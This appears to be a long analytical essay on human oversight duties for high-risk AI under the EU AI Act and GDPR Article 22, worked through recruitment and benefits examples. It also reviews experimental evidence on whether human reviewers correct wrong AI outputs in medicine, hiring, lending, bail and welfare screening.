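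BSI also says that the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which describes providers better than deployers. Even if the standard required a provider to calculate how many alerts one person could handle, the figure would bind the council only through the instructions. The legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard covers the requirements for the system itself, not the council's staffing duty under Article 26.

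Article 26(3) lets each deployer adjust its staffing to the work, and there is a reasonable case for this flexibility. A doctor checking an insulin dose and an officer checking a benefit claim need different amounts of time, and complicated claims take longer than simple ones. A fixed minimum of, say, five minutes would waste time on simple files and give a false impression of care on complicated ones.

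That argument is strong against setting one number for every system, but weaker against requiring each deployer to set and justify its own limit, which would allow for all these differences. Guidelines may help to fill the gap. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue them, so they will have to explain the deployer's duties as well as the provider's. They will not bind courts, but member states must take them into account in their rules on penalties.

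The provider must also monitor its system after sale, and deployers must pass on information where relevant. If ten councils reported that officers never rejected a recommendation, the provider could investigate whether the interface was the cause. But the Act does not specifically require deployers to report override rates, and a council may not want to tell the provider that its officers approve everything.

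### Who verifies compliance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself by checking its quality management system and technical documentation, which must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body, and their providers can sometimes avoid it by applying harmonised standards in full. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law.

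An outside assessor would probably be more critical of a poor interface than the company that designed it. But neither could show that oversight will work at the council, because the assessment takes place before the council has assigned anyone to oversee the system. The Act has no equivalent assessment of the deployer's arrangements.

Market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for checking those arrangements. They can demand documents, investigate, order corrections and have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through these authorities. If the documentation is not enough, such a body can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. These tests may show that a model is biased, but they do not have to involve the people who oversee it.

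The Omnibus divided this supervision further for some systems. The AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, one that can serve many different tasks. National authorities generally remain responsible for separate companies that deploy those systems. Suppose a recruiter misses unfair rejections partly because the screen hides the reasons and partly because she has 500 applications a day. The AI Office would examine the provider's screen, and a national authority would examine the employer's staffing. The national authority can ask the AI Office to assess the provider, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act.

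It is also unclear what evidence an inspector should look for. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which need considerable resources because people oversee AI in so many settings. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that the council has named its overseers, trained them and given them permission to override the system. To find out whether they catch wrong recommendations, she would have to observe them at work or give them some wrong recommendations as a test.

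Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a provider whose system fails to meet Article 14, or a deployer that breaches Article 26, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

Public bodies may face no fine, because each member state decides how far its authorities can be fined. The council could therefore have the same duties as a private deployer but face much lower penalties. The €15 million maximum fine does not apply to breaches of Articles 4 (AI literacy) and 27 (the impact assessment), so penalties for these depend largely on national law. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine operators of the systems it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

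### What an affected person can do

Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires the council to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people. Without that information, an applicant refused housing benefit after an officer accepted the system's recommendation might never suspect that software had played a part.

Article 86 then lets her ask the council for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. She can ask only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most uses in Annex III, and it applies even though an officer made the final decision. The council should tell her whether the system recommended the refusal and what part the officer played, but it need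 not tell her how many other files the officer handled that day.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. A council could argue that it owes no explanation under the article before then.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has breached the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Complainants need not prove that the breach changed the result in their own case. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, and the AI Office can use its powers in response to a complaint about a system it supervises. But Article 85 does not entitle complainants to a decision on their case. The GDPR lets people take a data protection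 authority to court if it fails to handle their complaint, but the AI Act contains no such right, though national law may provide one.

The applicant will also have trouble finding evidence. She can see that her benefit was refused, but not that the officer had no training or barely looked at the file. Logs might show how long the officer spent, but the council may be free to delete them after six months. The officer is much better placed to report the problem. Officers can also complain under Article 85, and Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

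Even a successful complaint may not change the applicant's benefit. The authority could order the council to train its officers or the provider to redesign the screen, which would help future applicants. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act gives her a right to have a person look at her case again. She would need to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, if it covers the decision, or on an ordinary appeal under national law.

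## How do the two provisions apply to the same decision?

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications for a job. It has bought a recruitment tool that ranks the applicants and proposes rejecting 1,600 of them. Two recruiters confirm the rejections in one eight-hour day. Each recruiter has 800 files, so she can spend only 36 seconds on each, even without a break. At about 250 words a minute, she can read 150 words in that time, well under half a page of a CV.

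*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes how such tools usually work. The software extracts information from each CV and from the job description, and converts both into numbers it can compare. It scores applicants by how closely they match the job, or has a language model score them, and gives recruiters a shortlist. Extraction is difficult because CV layouts vary so much. If the tool misses a job that an applicant listed in a sidebar, she gets a low score, and the recruiter has 36 seconds to notice the mistake.

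Assume that this happens in 2028, when the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools will have started and both laws apply.

### The same rejection under each law

Under the GDPR, the outcome depends on what the recruiters did. A rejection affects an applicant significantly, so Article 22 applies unless a person took a meaningful part in the decision. The 36 seconds alone do not settle this. A recruiter can confirm in ten seconds that an applicant lacks a required nursing licence, but if the tool rejected him as a poor match, she would have to read his CV to form her own view. If the recruiters reverse only four of the 1,600 proposals, a court that follows Schufa may also conclude that the ranking determined the outcome.

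The employer would then need an exception. The Article 29 Working Party's example of contractual necessity involved tens of thousands of applications. Here there are 2,000, so the two recruiters could spend ten minutes on every file and finish in about 21 working days. A regulator might well consider that a workable alternative to full automation.

The tool is high-risk under the AI Act whether the recruiters spend 36 seconds or an hour on each file. Annex III covers systems intended for recruitment, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change.

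| Question | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, mainly Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A rejection in which no person took a meaningful part | A tool intended for recruitment, whatever people do with it |
| Who owes it? | The employer, as controller | The software company, as provider, for the design; the employer, as deployer, for assigning overseers |
| When must the human act? | Before the rejection, to keep it outside Article 22; afterwards, on request, if an exception permits automation | While the tool is in use |
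| What must the human be able to do? | Consider the relevant data and change the decision | Understand and monitor the tool, interpret and override its output, and stop it |
| What can the applicant demand? | If Article 22 applies: human review, a chance to give her view and contest the result, and an explanation of the logic | Notice that the employer uses the tool and an explanation of its role, but no review |

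A job platform may have duties under Article 22 as well as the employer. If the platform calculates scores on its own account and employers follow them closely, it may itself be taking the decision, as Schufa was.

To obtain a human review under the GDPR, the applicant in the last row of the table has to argue that the recruiters contributed nothing of substance, which is difficult because she did not see them work. The AI Act's right to an explanation may help, because it applies even if a person made the final decision. If the employer has to describe what the recruiters did, she may learn enough to argue that Article 22 applies.

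### Changing the arrangement

The arrangement described could fail Article 22 even though the tool satisfies Article 14. The software company may have built a clear screen, good explanations and a working override. But the employer allowed only one day for 1,600 files, which probably breached its own duty under Article 26 to give overseers the necessary support.

Now suppose the recruiters pick 160 of the 1,600 proposed rejections at random and spend six minutes on each, while the tool rejects the other 1,440. Those 160 decisions may well be human, but the employer needs an exception for the rest.

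The sample may, however, work better than the full check as oversight of the tool. If one proposed rejection in twenty is wrong, the sample should contain about eight errors, and six minutes gives a recruiter a reasonable chance of spotting them. If she discovers that the tool ignores foreign degrees, she can stop the whole batch. Rare faults are harder to find this way. If the tool mishandled only 20 of the 1,600 files, the sample has about a one in eight chance of containing none of them.

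The employer could also let the tool send all 1,600 rejections overnight. Article 22 would then clearly apply, and the rejections would be unlawful unless an exception applied. Article 14 does not clearly forbid the arrangement, as long as a competent person can monitor the tool and stop it in time. Spain's AI supervisor would prefer someone to validate each rejection before it is sent.

If the employer has an exception, it might assign the recruiters only to applicants who complain. If 40 complain, the recruiters can spend 24 minutes on each case in a single day, phone the applicant and reverse the result, which could satisfy Article 22(3). This would be poor oversight under the AI Act, because the recruiters would see only the cases of people who suspected a mistake. The employer would need someone else to monitor the tool's results for the other 1,560 applicants.

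Careful human review does not make up for a badly designed tool either. If the recruiters read every CV for ten minutes and formed a view before looking at the rank, their decisions would fall outside Article 22. The software company would still breach Article 14 if its tool gave the recruiters no way to interpret the scores.

A tool can also exclude applicants without proposing any rejections. If it only ranks them, and recruiters read from the top until they have enough people to interview, nobody opens the file ranked 1,900th. According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post from a privacy software company, hiding low-ranked candidates from a recruiter's default view can determine outcomes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has considered a similar problem on online platforms, which the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay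 between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) leave open the possibility that selecting content for a user is a "decision" under Article 22, notably if it can have serious consequences. The consequences of a low rank are easier to see for a job application than for most social media posts.

Some screening falls under the GDPR alone. The AI Act covers only software that infers from its input how to generate an output, and the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system does this. An online form that rejects anyone who answers "no" to a question about a driving licence follows a rule that a person wrote. The form is probably not an AI system, so Article 14 would not apply, but its decisions are solely automated.

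### Part of the decision, or a check on it

These variations change how much the recruiters read, and some also change whether the process needs them at all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases a taxonomy on whether the process needs a person. Human involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without it. It is corrective if the process produces decisions by default and a person outside it can prevent, modify or override them. The paper compares the person to a gate in the first case and a switch in the second. It uses constitutive involvement to define "human in the loop" and corrective involvement to define "human on the loop".

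The recruiters act as a gate if the tool sends no rejection until one of them clicks "confirm". They act as a switch if the tool sends the rejections at five o'clock unless one of them objects. The screens and files may be identical in both cases, but if both recruiters go home sick, the tool still rejects 1,600 people when they are a switch and nobody when they are a gate.

Corrective involvement also varies in timing. Baum and Laux call it synchronous if the person can act before an output takes effect, even after some delay. The recruiters' review of a sample would be synchronous if the employer held back the whole batch until they had finished. If they checked the sample a week after the rejections went out, their involvement would be asynchronous and would mainly improve the next round. In anticipatory involvement, people set limits in advance and revise them based on the results. For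 example, the employer might bar the tool from rejecting anyone with five years' relevant experience.

On this account, human oversight under the AI Act is a demanding kind of corrective involvement. The overseer must be systematically prepared, and able to monitor the process and intervene to reduce risks substantially. Baum and Laux conclude that well-run supervision under Article 14 may protect people better than the human decision that the wording of Article 22 seems to require. A recruiter whose approval is required for every decision can still approve everything without checking it.

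The example supports them up to a point, since two recruiters rushing through 1,600 files could easily miss a fault that a careful sample would expose. But they compare supervision done well with human decision-making done badly. Regulators and courts already refuse to count a rubber stamp as meaningful involvement, so Article 22 requires more than its wording suggests. Supervision by sampling is also better at finding recurring faults than isolated ones. If the tool misread the dates on one woman's CV and nobody opened her file, the error would go uncorrected.

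Baum and Laux's taxonomy does not match the AI Act exactly, and they do not aim to explain the Act's terms. For example, Article 14 includes the rule that two people must confirm a remote biometric match, but by Baum and Laux's definitions those two people are a gate.

In the example, the recruiters may be both gate and overseer. Baum and Laux warn that a person who has to keep a process running can lose the distance she needs to judge it. Long use can have a similar effect, since a recruiter who has read ranked lists for a year may have adopted the tool's criteria for a good candidate and would then be a weak check on it. Baum and Laux suggest having someone independent review overall patterns, or designing the system to show where the operator's judgement differs from a separate benchmark. The employer could appoint an analyst who compares rejection rates between groups and doesn't process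 applications.

### Two ways out of the rules

An employer can keep its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR by having people actually make them. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some recruitment tools from high-risk classification, but human decision-making is not enough for a tool to qualify.

Article 6(3) exempts a system that Annex III covers if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

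- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

Software that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify for an exception, but the ranking tool would not. On its AI Act help site, the European Commission discusses a similar system that identifies profiles matching recruiters' criteria and generates a shortlist. The Commission considers that no exception applies, given the system's tasks and its material influence on the outcome. Angene (2026) tells employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that such influence can make a tool high-risk even if a human makes the final decision.

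The ranking tool could not qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3) in any case, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes using personal data to predict someone's performance at work, and a suitability score does much the same. The exclusion makes sense because the exemption is for systems that leave the real assessment to somebody else. A profile is already an assessment, and a recruiter who reads it starts from that assessment, even if the provider calls it preparatory.

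Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot exempt a system just by requiring a human to take part. It also cannot split the tool into separate modules for reading, scoring and sorting CVs and claim that each performs a minor task. The Commission would assess the modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision, including when the modules are AI agents that work together.

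If a provider markets a general-purpose system for almost any use and does not consistently exclude recruitment, the Commission would treat recruitment as part of the system's intended purpose. If the provider does exclude recruitment but a recruiter still asks the system to rank the 2,000 applicants, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose. The employer would then take on the design duties in Article 14, which it has little chance of meeting for a model that another company built.

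Whether a decision is "solely" automated under the GDPR therefore depends on how recruiters work, while Article 6(3) depends on what the system is for. An employer's position under the GDPR can change from one day to the next, because careful recruiters may start to approve everything when they fall behind. A provider relies on Article 6(3) before it sells the system. It must document which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The GDPR has no public register of employers who consider their decisions human, so an authority may learn of a doubtful case only through an investigation or a complaint.

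### Enforcement in 2027

On 11 November 2026, the EDPB chose automated decision-making in recruitment, including by AI, as the topic of its sixth coordinated enforcement action. The action will start during 2027 and focus on tools that screen candidates, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access. National data protection authorities take part voluntarily.

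The EDPB's announcement does not say what evidence authorities will request, but the employer in the example might have to explain why its log shows 1,600 rejections that took 36 seconds each. The action will begin before the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools apply, so authorities will at first judge the human role under the GDPR alone.

The EDPB and the Commission are also preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS expected them later that year. In March, an EU official said the guidelines would not wait for the pending legislative changes (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, suggested in June that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. No draft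 had appeared by early December. Employers therefore have no joint official guidance on whether the same two recruiters can make the decisions for GDPR purposes and oversee the tool for AI Act purposes.

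## Do human reviewers catch and correct wrong outputs?

Suppose a benefits office runs 1,000 applications through a system that proposes to approve or refuse each one, and 50 of the proposals are wrong. An officer reviews them all and corrects 40% of the wrong proposals, which removes 20 errors. She also overrides 3% of the 950 correct proposals, which adds about 28. The office ends up with about 58 wrong decisions, eight more than if it had accepted every proposal unread.

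Review reduces errors only if it corrects more outputs than it spoils:

(share wrong × detection rate) > (share right × false override rate)

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs that she overturns. In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 and the right side is 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285. To break even, the officer would have to catch 57% of the wrong proposals or overturn only about 2% of the correct ones.

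The formula is correct only if every override flips the result, as it does when the only options are yes and no. If the officer changes an amount of money, she may replace one wrong figure with another, even if the new one is closer. The formula also gives all errors the same weight. Refusing a family its rent money usually does more harm than overpaying one, so an office might accept 28 new overpayments to correct 20 wrongful refusals.

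A more accurate system is harder to improve by review. If 20% of outputs are wrong, the detection rate must be more than four times the false override rate for review to improve accuracy. It must be more than 19 times as high if 5% are wrong, and more than 99 times if 1% are wrong. An officer who overrides at random lowers accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time.

Many experiments compare people who have an AI system's advice with people who don't. This helps an organisation decide whether to buy the system, but testing whether a reviewer is a safeguard requires comparing reviewed outputs with unreviewed ones. The two comparisons often give different answers. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments on combinations of humans and AI. On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of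 the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

### Clinicians reading scans

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues as an example of Article 14's awareness duty failing. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals checked the same 200 cases for a torn knee ligament twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without. Bauer reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with the AI, meaning that a clinician had been right without the AI but followed its wrong diagnosis when it was shown.

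The figure is correct but gives a poor idea of the overall result. With the AI, the clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 diagnoses, the AI misled them 132 times and corrected them 833 times. Those 132 cases are a large share of the errors mainly because the clinicians made only 290 errors with the AI.

In the published results, the AI was wrong in 9.1% of the diagnoses. The clinicians gave the right answer in about two-thirds of those cases and departed from a correct AI diagnosis less than 1% of the time, so their review cut errors from about 91 per 1,000 to 36. The wrong diagnoses still influenced them, since they got 77% of the same cases right without the AI.

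In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists rated mammograms much less accurately when the suggested rating they saw was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

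The table applies the rates from both studies to 1,000 outputs, with the imaginary benefits officer for comparison.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs | Corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits officer (example) | 50 | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| Clinicians, knee scans | 91 | 61 | 6 | 36 |
| Inexperienced radiologists, mammograms | 300 | 59 | 142 | 383 |
| Very experienced radiologists, mammograms | 300 | 137 | 124 | 287 |

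The inexperienced radiologists would have made fewer errors by copying every suggestion, even though three in ten were wrong. The very experienced ones were barely more accurate than the suggestions. Automation bias was only part of the problem, because both groups also rejected many correct suggestions.

Several differences between the experiments may explain the gap. Looking for one kind of injury is a narrower task than choosing a point on a scale. The knee clinicians also saw the AI's confidence in each diagnosis, and before the test they had seen examples of its correct and incorrect diagnoses. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, so they learned to trust the system just before it began making wrong ones.

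The clinicians had trouble noticing when the AI misled them. The researchers interviewed 20 of those who had read the knee scans, and all 20 denied that it had misled them. One said that the AI's mistakes were obvious.

### Recruiters and lenders

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who do the kind of work that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Before that, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used these results to train AI systems to predict who would work or repay well.

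Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. A third decided without AI grades. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well.

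The advice did not improve their choices. On a loan of 100 points, bankers who saw the generic AI's grades got back 109.8 points on average, and bankers without AI got back 109.1. Always following the generic AI would have returned 119.8. Recruiters with the generic AI chose people who solved about 60 sums, compared with about 65 for the AI's choices. The professionals did no better than random selection. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time.

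The AI systems' advantage would probably have been smaller with new applicants. The systems had learned from the same pool of applicants that the professionals were judging, and the researchers did not test the systems on a separate group.

The professionals were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to prefer women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to choose fewer Italians. The fair AI did not remove the bias by nationality, because the professionals were themselves biased by nationality.

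The researchers had warned the professionals who saw the generic AI that it took account of gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They still followed it no less than the other professionals followed the fair AI. A software company might give overseers a similar warning to meet the AI Act's duty on awareness of automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

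*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes the professionals' behaviour as algorithm aversion instead of automation bias. That fits the low rate at which they followed advice. But the generic AI still shifted their choices towards men and Germans, so people can absorb a system's bias even when they follow its advice too little to benefit from its accuracy.

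Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both over-reliance and prejudice in three earlier experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person being assessed, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither over-reliance on the algorithm nor an effect of stereotypes. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

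The Joint Research Centre's results partly agree with these. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI, and the AI's bias was an additional influence.

### Judges and risk scores

American courts have used risk scores for years to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. In an experiment published by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in 2019, people recruited online predicted what defendants would do if released. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, participants who saw an algorithm's score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. They could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and the scores affected their predictions about black and white defendants differently. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government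 Algorithms* (2021) challenged governments' reliance on human oversight.

In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Real judges also often depart from algorithmic advice. In one trial cited in *Man and machine*, they followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions, 70% of the time.

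It is hard to tell whether a judge was right to override an algorithm's recommendation, because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang developed statistical methods to account for this missing information and applied them to bail decisions. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

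The minority seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. *Man and machine* reports that a model with additional information about the cases was better at predicting the decisions of judges who outperformed the algorithm, and worse at predicting the other judges' decisions. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. If a court gives all its judges the same power to override the algorithm, a few will therefore correct its errors, but most will add errors.

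A risk tool can still improve a court's overall results. *Man and machine* cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that associated such tools with small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. But the meta-analysis compares courts with and without a tool, so it doesn't show whether judges corrected the tool's mistakes.

Judges may also be better at noticing some kinds of mistake than others. A study of sentencing in Maryland examined recommendations that officials had calculated incorrectly by hand. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences, but to discount those that were too severe. If judges catch errors in only one direction, the average sentence can change even if the total number of errors stays much the same.

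### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch, Polish job centres used an automated system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an HIIG article by Jędrzej Niklas, reports that the system gave between zero and eight points to each of 24 pieces of information from registration and an interview, such as age, disability and time out of work. The interview questions sounded open-ended, but the clerk had to choose from a fixed list of answers, with 22 options for the question about the main obstacle to finding work.

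About a third of the unemployed received the third profile, which excluded them from most programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the unemployed had no right to appeal their profile. This made the clerk the main safeguard against a mistake. The designers had intended the system to advise clerks, who would make the final decision.

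Clerks reportedly accepted the automated profile in 99.4% of cases, so they changed about six in 1,000. An override rate does not show how many errors reviewers missed. But if 5% of the profiles were wrong, for example, the clerks corrected at most six of every 50 errors, or 12%. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, has the same limitation because it measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI.

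The Polish clerks could also influence a profile without overriding it. According to HIIG, many treated the computer as the final decision-maker and others used the profile as part of a broader assessment, but some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. If a clerk chose an answer to get the desired profile, the override figures would not include it. The official rate may therefore understate how much discretion clerks used, though not necessarily how many errors they corrected.

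Clerks had practical reasons not to make changes openly, including the logging and ministry checks that the Dutch regulator later described. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, found that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology shaped how staff supervised it. It argues that earlier research concentrated too much on the limits of human thinking. Rules that made a profile difficult to change would have discouraged even a clerk with no automation bias.

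### A child-welfare hotline

Staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, behaved very differently. They decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later enter care or be the subject of another call. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a case with the highest scores for entering care. A software fault then made some of the scores wrong.

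*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) used this fault as a natural experiment. It recalculated what the tool should have shown and compared that with what staff had seen and done, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

After the tool arrived, staff investigated more of the cases it would rate as very risky and fewer of those it would rate as low-risk. But they did not always follow it. They sent forward 66% of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

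On its own, the gap between 66% and 57% is modest. Staff still sent forward more than half of the wrongly marked cases, and they also closed many that the tool had marked correctly. Those closures were not necessarily errors, because staff weighed the score alongside what the caller had said and any recent investigation. For the same reason, the formula for when review helps does not apply exactly to these rates.

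The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, hotline staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families. They judged that more than half of those with underestimated scores needed help and opened a case for them, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

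The error was also of a kind that people are well placed to catch. The fault often made the tool count zero records when some existed. Staff could open the county's database and see a criminal record or an earlier welfare case that the score did not reflect. If the tool had instead given slightly too much weight to poverty in every case, no single file would have looked wrong.

### What the better reviewers had

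The hotline staff had information that the faulty score missed, and the small group of judges who outperformed the bail algorithm also had information it lacked. Polish clerks met the unemployed in person and could have learned things that the 24 items left out, but the rules gave them little room to act on what they learned. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only details that the AI had also used, so they had no independent way to tell that a particular grade was wrong.

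The reviewer must also be able to tell which information matters. The bankers and recruiters gained nothing from their freedom to disagree, and the weaker judges seem to have given too much weight to dramatic facts. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* used simulations to test systems that withhold some of the AI's advice and leave those cases to the human. Withholding advice helped more when the human was more accurate than the AI, and showing all the advice was better when the AI was more accurate. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found much the same pattern.

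Reviewers need time, though the evidence for this is mixed. *Check the box!*, an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues on selecting job applicants, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. Yet the clinicians who read the knee scans averaged 9.4 seconds per scan with the AI and 14 seconds without it, and still became more accurate. Spending less time does no harm when the AI is right, but reviewers may also spend less time on the cases where it is wrong, which look much like the others.

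Feedback might help them to tell these cases apart, but few reviewers receive any. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, 13 of the professionals discussed how they used AI and complained that they could not judge their decisions because they never learned the results. They also asked for guidance on when to override. Reviewers' own impressions are a poor substitute for feedback, since the professionals who said they had relied on the AI in the experiment were no more likely than the others to have followed its recommendations.

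In many jobs, feedback also comes mainly from the applicants who were accepted. A bank learns when a borrower it accepted fails to repay, but not whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. A reviewer may therefore become good at spotting bad risks that the system missed but remain unaware of good applicants that the system wrongly rejected. Article 22 of the GDPR is most likely to concern these rejected applicants.

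Incentives also matter, but they cannot replace information. The Joint Research Centre paid people for good choices, and they still did no better than chance. In Poland, staff had reason to fear that a change would get them into trouble. The hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a marked case, but they still closed such cases about a third of the time. Asking a supervisor who can discuss the case is probably less intimidating than justifying a change to a ministry afterwards.

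The employer's wishes can also discourage a justified override. The professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. If an organisation accepts a biased ranking, a recruiter who notices the bias may not correct it.

### From experiments to trained staff and current systems

Professional experience helps reviewers resist wrong outputs, but does not make them reliable. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of these cases wrong. In the knee study, wrong diagnoses misled clinicians at every level of expertise. Lack of training could therefore explain the results of Green and Chen's experiment, which used untrained volunteers, but not those of most of the other studies.

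A better objection is that experiments often give professionals a task at which they have no skill. Working in a bank doesn't teach people to guess from a stranger's age and income whether the stranger will return money in a game. A loan officer who can phone the applicant and check a payslip might do much better than the bankers in the experiment, or might do worse because she has less time and has to worry about her manager's reaction.

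Experiments also contain far more errors than a good system would produce. In the mammogram study, 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, and the readers did not know that the AI was fictional. People tend to overlook things they rarely encounter. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, modelled on searching luggage, participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose system is usually right may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than experiments suggest.

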